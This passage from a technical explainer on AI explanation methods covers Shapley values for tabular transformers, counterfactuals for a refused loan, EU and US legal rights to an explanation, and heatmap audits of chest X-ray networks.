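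Keeping the column in the context and marking it as missing for the new applicant works much worse. When Olsen and Christensen used TabPFN to estimate conditional expectations for another model, marking columns as missing gave an error of 7.28 on the abalone data, versus 1.14 when they left the columns out. They suspect the artificial training tables contained too few columns with every value missing. Convolutional image networks have a similar problem with missing patches, so this failure comes from the model's training, even though the data are tabular.

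TabPFN can also be much less accurate than a tree-based estimator at explaining random forests. When Olsen and Christensen explained a random forest trained on wine data, TabPFN's error was between 0.129 and 0.145, while separate random forests had an error of 0.071. They describe TabPFN as only slightly worse on such models, which is hard to reconcile with an error almost twice as large. A bank that uses TabPFN to explain its tree ensemble should first compare it with a tree-based estimator.

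Other researchers build the explanation into the transformer. ShapPFN, the model in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), learns to produce Shapley values along with its predictions. It took 0.06 seconds where KernelSHAP took 610, and it predicted about as well as the model without explanations. Its values closely matched KernelSHAP's (R² = 0.963), which is strong evidence that it reproduces KernelSHAP, including any errors KernelSHAP makes on unrealistic rows.

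*ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method that estimates Shapley values using only the rows and the model's predictions, without access to the model. This could help an auditor when a lender won't let them run its model. The method can show which columns go with the predictions, but not always which ones the model uses. If every past applicant with a permanent job owns a home and no other applicant does, a model that uses only the job and one that uses only home ownership can make identical predictions on all the records, and the method then has to give them the same explanation.

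A refused applicant might also ask which past applicants led to her refusal. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for tabular transformers. The direct method is to delete one past applicant, run the model again and record the change in its error, but this takes one run per past applicant. Influence functions, a standard shortcut for trained models, estimate how each case changed the weights. They don't work here because the transformer reads the past applicants as context, which doesn't change its weights.

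TICDA instead takes the transformer's internal representation of each row and fits a simple linear model to those representations. The influence of past applicant i on new applicant q is

sᵢ = (m_qᵀ H⁻¹ mᵢ) × (r_qᵀ rᵢ)

where m is a row's representation, H adjusts for how the representations vary and r is the linear model's error on that row. A past applicant helps the prediction if the transformer represents the two people similarly and the linear model errs in the same direction for both.

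Benihaddadene and colleagues tested the method on 38 datasets. It took under three seconds and detected deliberately mislabelled rows with an AUC of 0.88 on one transformer and 0.89 on another. Its estimates of each row's influence on its own prediction had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.67 with the effects of actually deleting the row, compared with 0.20 for Integrated Gradients on the first transformer. But its estimates of influence on other cases, which are closer to what the refused applicant wants, had a correlation of only 0.33 on the second. The formula also requires the new applicant's true outcome, which the bank doesn't yet know. The method is therefore better suited to finding mislabelled rows than to explaining her refusal.

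Neural networks for tabular data can also have interpretable internal features. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* introduces XNNTab, which learns features that are each meant to represent a single idea and predicts from a weighted sum of them. An automated procedure names the features. XNNTab's reported accuracy matches or exceeds that of opaque neural networks. For the bank, the explanation would be a short list of combinations, such as a low income with a large loan, which a list of separate columns can't express. A loan officer would still need to check that each name fits the applicants who activate the feature.

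## Two uses worked through: a refused loan and a chest X-ray

Many explanation methods work on both tabular data and images, so a bank or a hospital has to choose one based on the question someone is asking. Each case below covers, in order, who is asking and why, which model is in use, which methods suit the question, which settings to fix, which tests to run and what to report. All figures for the loan applicant and the hospital's neural network are invented.

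### The loan: three questions

The applicant asked for 12,000 and the bank refused. Three different questions can follow:

- Why did the bank refuse her? She asks this to find mistakes or to contest the decision.
- What would change the result? She asks this because she wants to apply again.
- Does the model treat groups of applicants fairly? An auditor asks this, and may tell the bank to change the model.

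The bank uses a tree ensemble, which rules out LRP. For the first question, Shapley values with the marginal expectation remain a good default. Sarpong and Commey give the same advice for tree models and recommend adding conditional values only where the link between columns is structural and meaningful.

### Why she was refused depends on the comparison group

Suppose a simple model gives points for five columns, adds them up and approves anyone with at least 260. A column's marginal Shapley value is the applicant's points for that column minus the comparison group's average. The bank could compare her with all applicants, or with those it only narrowly approved.

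| Column | Her points | Average, all applicants | Difference | Average, narrowly approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 30 | 60 | −30 | 34 | −4 |
| Income | 60 | 80 | −20 | 64 | −4 |
| Loan size | 50 | 60 | −10 | 62 | −12 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 50 | −10 | 58 | −18 |
| Years in current job | 45 | 50 | −5 | 44 | +1 |
| Total | 225 | 300 | −75 | 262 | −37 |

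If we compare her form with those of all applicants, the leading reasons for the refusal are a short credit history and a low income. If we compare it only with those of applicants who were narrowly approved, the leading reasons are missed payments and the size of the loan, even though her form and the model are the same.

US lenders have faced this choice for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways to pick those reasons from a scoring system. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the passing score. Another uses the average of all applicants instead. A lender could therefore lawfully send either list. For an additive model, both methods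 use marginal Shapley values, but with different backgrounds.

Applicants who were narrowly approved are the better comparison group for this applicant, because comparing her with them shows what separated her from people who got a loan. The bank should choose the group before it sees any results, so that it can't pick whichever list makes it look better.

The commentary also requires that the reasons relate to factors the system scored, and it says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The requirement is a legal argument against using conditional Shapley values in the letter to the applicant, because a column can have a nonzero value even if the system didn't score it.

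### Grouping columns that belong together

Suppose the form records missed payments in three columns: the number in the past year, the number in the past two years and the months since the last one. Their contributions of −7, −6 and −5 add up to the −18 in the table. If the table lists them separately, each ranks below the loan size, at −12, even though missed payments as a whole are the main reason for the refusal.

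Listing related columns separately can also exaggerate their effect. If two columns about income contribute −15 and +12 points, the first would head the list, although together they lower the applicant's score by only 3 points.

Adding up the separate values is exact when the model is additive. If the model has interactions, it is better to treat the group as one player in the Shapley calculation, revealing all its columns together and taking their replacement values from the same past applicant. The two approaches give different totals for f = x₁x₂x₃ with all three inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero. Separately, each input gets 1/3, so the first two add up to 2/3. If those two form one player, the group gets 1/2 and x₃ gets 1/2.

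Grouping also makes the calculation smaller. If the bank's 12 real columns form eight groups, there are 256 subsets, and an exact answer with 1,000 background applicants requires 256,000 model runs. Grouping also avoids some impossible rows, such as one that pairs a new income with an old debt-to-income ratio. In their illustrative credit report, Sarpong and Commey give a correlation of 0.71 between those two columns and warn that marginal values understate their joint effect.

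The bank should group the columns by meaning and define the groups in advance. A group as broad as "financial situation" would top almost every list, and the applicant would learn nothing from it.

### What would change the result

Acting on the leading reasons may not be enough to get the loan approved. If the applicant matched the narrowly approved applicants on both missed payments and loan size, she would gain 18 + 12 = 30 points and reach 255, which is still a refusal.

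A counterfactual explanation answers her second question directly. It describes a changed version of the case that gets the other decision, usually with as little change as possible:

minimise Σⱼ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / sⱼ, subject to f(x′) ≥ 260

Here x is her form, x′ is the changed form, and sⱼ is a scale that makes different columns comparable, such as each column's typical spread. Suppose a loan of 9,000 would earn 18 more points and a loan of 6,000 would earn 36 more. Having one missed payment on record instead of two would earn another 18. She then has two ways to reach 261:

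- Ask for 6,000 instead of 12,000.
- Ask for 9,000, and wait until one missed payment drops off her record.

The nearest option depends on the scale. If sⱼ is 4,000 for the loan and 1 for missed payments, the first option has a distance of 6,000/4,000 = 1.5 and the second 3,000/4,000 + 1 = 1.75. If sⱼ is 2,000 for the loan, the distances are 3 and 2.5, so the second option is nearer. Counterfactuals replace the choice of a comparison group with a choice of distance, so the bank should give her both options and let her decide which is easier.

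Neither option changes the length of her credit history, which was the top reason for the refusal when she was compared with all applicants. She can't lengthen it quickly, so the search should hold it fixed, along with her age.

*Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) describes several ways to run the search. One follows the model's gradient, so it can't handle the bank's tree ensemble. LORE generates artificial cases with a genetic algorithm and extracts rules from them, including rules that lead to a different outcome. A third method steers the search towards a typical case of the desired class, which makes the result more realistic, but it also needs a differentiable classifier.

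For a small ensemble, the bank can search exhaustively. The output changes only when a value crosses a threshold in one of the trees, so for each column the bank needs to try only one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds, one below the lowest and one above the highest. Two columns with 50 thresholds each give 51² = 2,601 combinations, which are quick to run. Each further column multiplies that number, so a more efficient search becomes worthwhile as columns are added.

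The main test is to run the changed form through the model, once the bank has recalculated every dependent column, including all three records of missed payments. The bank should also look for a larger margin, because 261 is only one point above the cut-off and a retrained model could easily refuse the same form. Even then, the result applies only to the form as changed, and her income and other debts could change during a year of waiting.

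### Whether the model treats groups fairly

The auditor first needs approval rates and error rates for each group, measured on many applicants, which no explanation of a single refusal can provide. Error rates are hard to measure because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Shapley values can then help show which features contribute to a gap between two groups' average scores. Each applicant's contributions add up to her score minus a common average, so the gap equals the sum of the differences in the groups' average contributions. If men average 306 points and women 294, the gap of 12 might split into 7 for years in the current job, 4 for income and 1 for loan size.

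That directs the auditor to the job column, which may matter because career breaks reset the count. Whether the bank may use the column depends on the law and on how well the column predicts repayment. A model can discriminate by sex even when the contribution for sex is zero, as the census experiment by Frye and colleagues showed. Any audit should therefore start with the outcome figures.

### What European law requires in late 2026

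In the leading European case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and its information suggested that her credit was good.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a right to an explanation. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. However, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

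That last passage comes close to describing a counterfactual, although the judges didn't prescribe any method. A bare list of Shapley values may well be too technical. A short list of reasons with one or two counterfactuals seems a safer way to comply with the ruling, provided the reasons cover only columns the model uses.

A company that claims the information is a trade secret must still show it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling. The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but the same court ruled in 2023, in the SCHUFA case, that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

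Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation from whoever used the system to make the decision. The explanation covers the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, and the right applies even if the decision wasn't fully automated. The right is limited to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The law firm Cooley includes credit among the uses affected.

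It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and their main obligations, to 2 December 2027, but it didn't postpone Article 86 by name. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date.

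A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until the classification applies, while an applicant could argue that her right is already in force. The Omnibus also helps lenders, because most high-risk systems already in service when the postponed rules take effect will fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A bank would be unwise to rely on these arguments, since the GDPR right already covers fully automated refusals.

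### The X-ray: checking one reading

Di Martino and Delmastro distinguish three audiences in health care. Clinicians want grounds for trusting a system, developers have to make it reliable, and patients need an explanation they can follow. In this example, a network has flagged a chest X-ray for pneumonia, and the radiologist wants to know whether it found something she should look at again. The hospital's audit team wants to know whether the network can be trusted across thousands of patients.

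The network is DenseNet-121, a convolutional design that researchers often use for chest X-rays. The radiologist is asking about location, so Grad-CAM and LRP are both suitable. LRP takes more preparation than usual because DenseNet places batch normalisation just before ReLU, where the usual merging of layers doesn't work directly. Grad-CAM is easier to run, but on an X-ray 350 mm wide, each cell in its 7 by 7 grid is 50 mm wide. That is good enough for an infected lobe of the lung, but a nodule 10 mm across would fill only about 3% of a cell.

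The hospital should also fix one colour scale for all maps, so that doubtful readings don't glow as brightly as obvious ones.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Adriel Saporta and colleagues measured how well such maps locate disease. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark. The team scored seven heatmap methods on how much their maps overlapped the first two radiologists' outlines and on whether each map's highest point fell inside them.

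Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but all of them located disease significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as expected from such large cells. Its maps were also more accurate when the network was more confident. A radiologist will therefore tend to get the worst maps when the network is less confident, which is when she most needs help.

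Like scores based on the outlined objects in CLEVR-XAI, these scores measure location rather than faithfulness. A faithful map would overlap poorly with the diseased area if the network had used only part of it.

### Why the right region doesn't mean the right reading

Suppose the map highlights a white patch in the lower right lung. The patch could be pneumonia, but it could also be fluid, a collapsed section of lung or a tumour. The map would highlight the same place whether the network classified the patch correctly or mistook fluid for pneumonia.

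The radiologist learns little from a map that falls on a visible patch, as some invented figures show. Of 100 X-rays that the network flags, 70 show pneumonia and 30 don't. The map falls on a visible patch in 63 of the 70 correct cases and 24 of the 30 mistaken ones. Seeing such a map therefore raises the chance that the reading is right from 70% to only 63 / (63 + 24) ≈ 72%.

A badly placed map can be more useful than a well-placed one. If the map highlights the shoulder, she has good reason to doubt the network's reading. In this example, 6 of the 13 badly placed maps belong to mistaken readings, so the chance that the network is right falls to 54%.

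The raw confidence score is not a reliable substitute for a map. On three artificial tables, Katakam's neural networks had an average confidence of about 0.94 when they were wrong and 0.99 when they were right. The hospital should calibrate the probability on data from its own patients and display it next to the map.

Two of the earlier tests are quick enough to run on a single X-ray. The first compares the map with one for another finding, such as fluid, and the second covers the highlighted area with two different fills. If the maps look the same, or the pneumonia score hardly changes with either fill, the software should warn the radiologist.

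### The X-ray: auditing the model

During the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The training sets usually took positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so a network could use any difference between the sources to predict the disease.

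They reproduced this set-up and found that the networks were nearly perfect on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but their AUC fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on X-rays from other hospitals. Heatmaps showed that the networks often relied on areas outside the lungs, including the letters that mark the left or right side. The team also trained generative networks to turn a positive X-ray into a convincing negative one, and looked at what changed.

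DeGrave and colleagues warn that a test at another hospital isn't enough either. If the new hospital follows the same practice, such as using a different scanner for its sickest patients, the shortcut will keep working there.

These maps succeeded partly because a person can see at once that a letter is irrelevant to an infection. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested a harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks to depend on planted signals and checked whether explanations would reveal a signal to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some attributions also suggested a dependence that didn't exist.

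Generated images can show which features a classifier uses, as well as where they are. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (2023), DeGrave and colleagues used a generative network to alter photographs of skin until a classifier's melanoma prediction changed, and dermatologists then described the differences. The five classifiers used some features that dermatologists also use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, but they also used the colour balance of the photograph and the texture of the surrounding skin. The altered photographs are counterfactual explanations, like the changed loan form. One risk is that the generative network may also alter things the classifier doesn't use.

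A hospital can combine these approaches:

1. Compare accuracy by scanner, ward, hospital and patient group.
2. Compute a heatmap for every flagged picture and cluster the maps, which is how researchers found the source tag in the horse photographs.
3. List suspects from the clusters and from staff who know how the pictures were taken.
4. Edit each suspect feature in and out of real X-rays and record how the score changes.
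5. Repeat the audit after any change of scanner or model.

The fourth step matters most, as it did for the source tag. If pasting one hospital's side marker onto another hospital's X-rays raises the pneumonia score, the network is faulty even if its maps look sensible.

### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model based on a few columns of data. Participants who could see a simple model's workings predicted its output better than others did. But they followed its good advice no more closely, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suggest that the extra detail overloaded them.

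Those participants were not professionals. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Kasun Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with fraud analysts, under conditions closer to the analysts' real work. They found no evidence that the explanations improved decisions, and their conclusions were very different from those of the earlier experiment. Explanations shown to a loan officer therefore need a trial on real applications before the bank claims any benefit.

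The best evidence on chest X-rays comes from *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. In it, 457 hospital clinicians reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their X-rays. Some clinicians saw only the AI's predictions, and others also saw heatmaps. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time.

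| AI's advice | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps for the biased model gave clinicians a chance to notice that it was using irrelevant features, but by the study's estimate they recovered only 2.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations are often justified as a safeguard against faulty models, but these heatmaps provided little protection.

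In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Drew Prinster and colleagues had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with advice from an AI, which was explained either by marking the relevant area on the image or by showing similar earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked area and 85.3% with the earlier cases. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. Marking the area seems mainly to make the advice more persuasive, which helps only when the advice is correct.

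The study had no group that saw the prediction without an explanation, so it can't show how much the marked area adds. It still makes sense for the hospital to ask radiologists to record their own reading before they see the network's. They can then use the map as a prompt for a second look without it shaping their first impression.

### What to record beside an explanation

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attributions, which they offer as a suggestion and not as an agreed standard. The first three items describe the question, the next four the method and the last three the evidence. The record should begin with one more entry, the name of the person asking and the decision that depends on the answer. Filled in for the two cases, with invented results, it might look like this:

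| Item | Refused loan | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Model and explained output | Tree ensemble, version and training dates; log-odds of repayment | DenseNet-121, version and training hospitals; pneumonia score before conversion to a probability |
| Features and display | 12 columns in eight groups; signed contributions | 7 by 7 cells, enlarged; negative values removed; fixed colour scale |
| Baseline | 1,000 narrowly approved applicants | None for the map |
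| Meaning of a missing feature | Marginal expectation; each group replaced as a whole | Nothing removed for the map; blurring and inpainting for the covering test |
| Path or sampling | All 256 subsets of groups | Last convolutional layer; no sampling |
| Guarantees | Contributions add up to the gap from the group's average | Values don't add up to the score |
| Approximation | Exact for this background; leading reasons unchanged with a second sample of 1,000 | No random steps |
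| Sanity check | Contributions changed after retraining on shuffled outcomes | Map changed after randomising the weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | Removing the leading groups moved the score most; small changes to the form kept the order | Covering the area lowered the probability from 0.81 to 0.46 (blurred) and 0.52 (inpainted); slight noise left the map almost unchanged |
| Known weaknesses | Some unrealistic rows; contributions don't predict the effect of a change | Shows location only; unreliable for small findings |

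If a second method gives a different answer, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking the entries in order before calling the difference a real disagreement. Both methods must explain the same output for the same features, with the same baseline and meaning of "missing", and the sampling error must be small enough.

The full record belongs in the file, but the applicant's letter can be much shorter: "Compared with applicants we narrowly approved, you had more missed payments and asked for a larger loan. Our model would have approved a loan of 6,000 with everything else on your form unchanged." The note under the X-ray can be shorter still: "This map shows roughly where the network found evidence for pneumonia, but it does not show that the patient has it."
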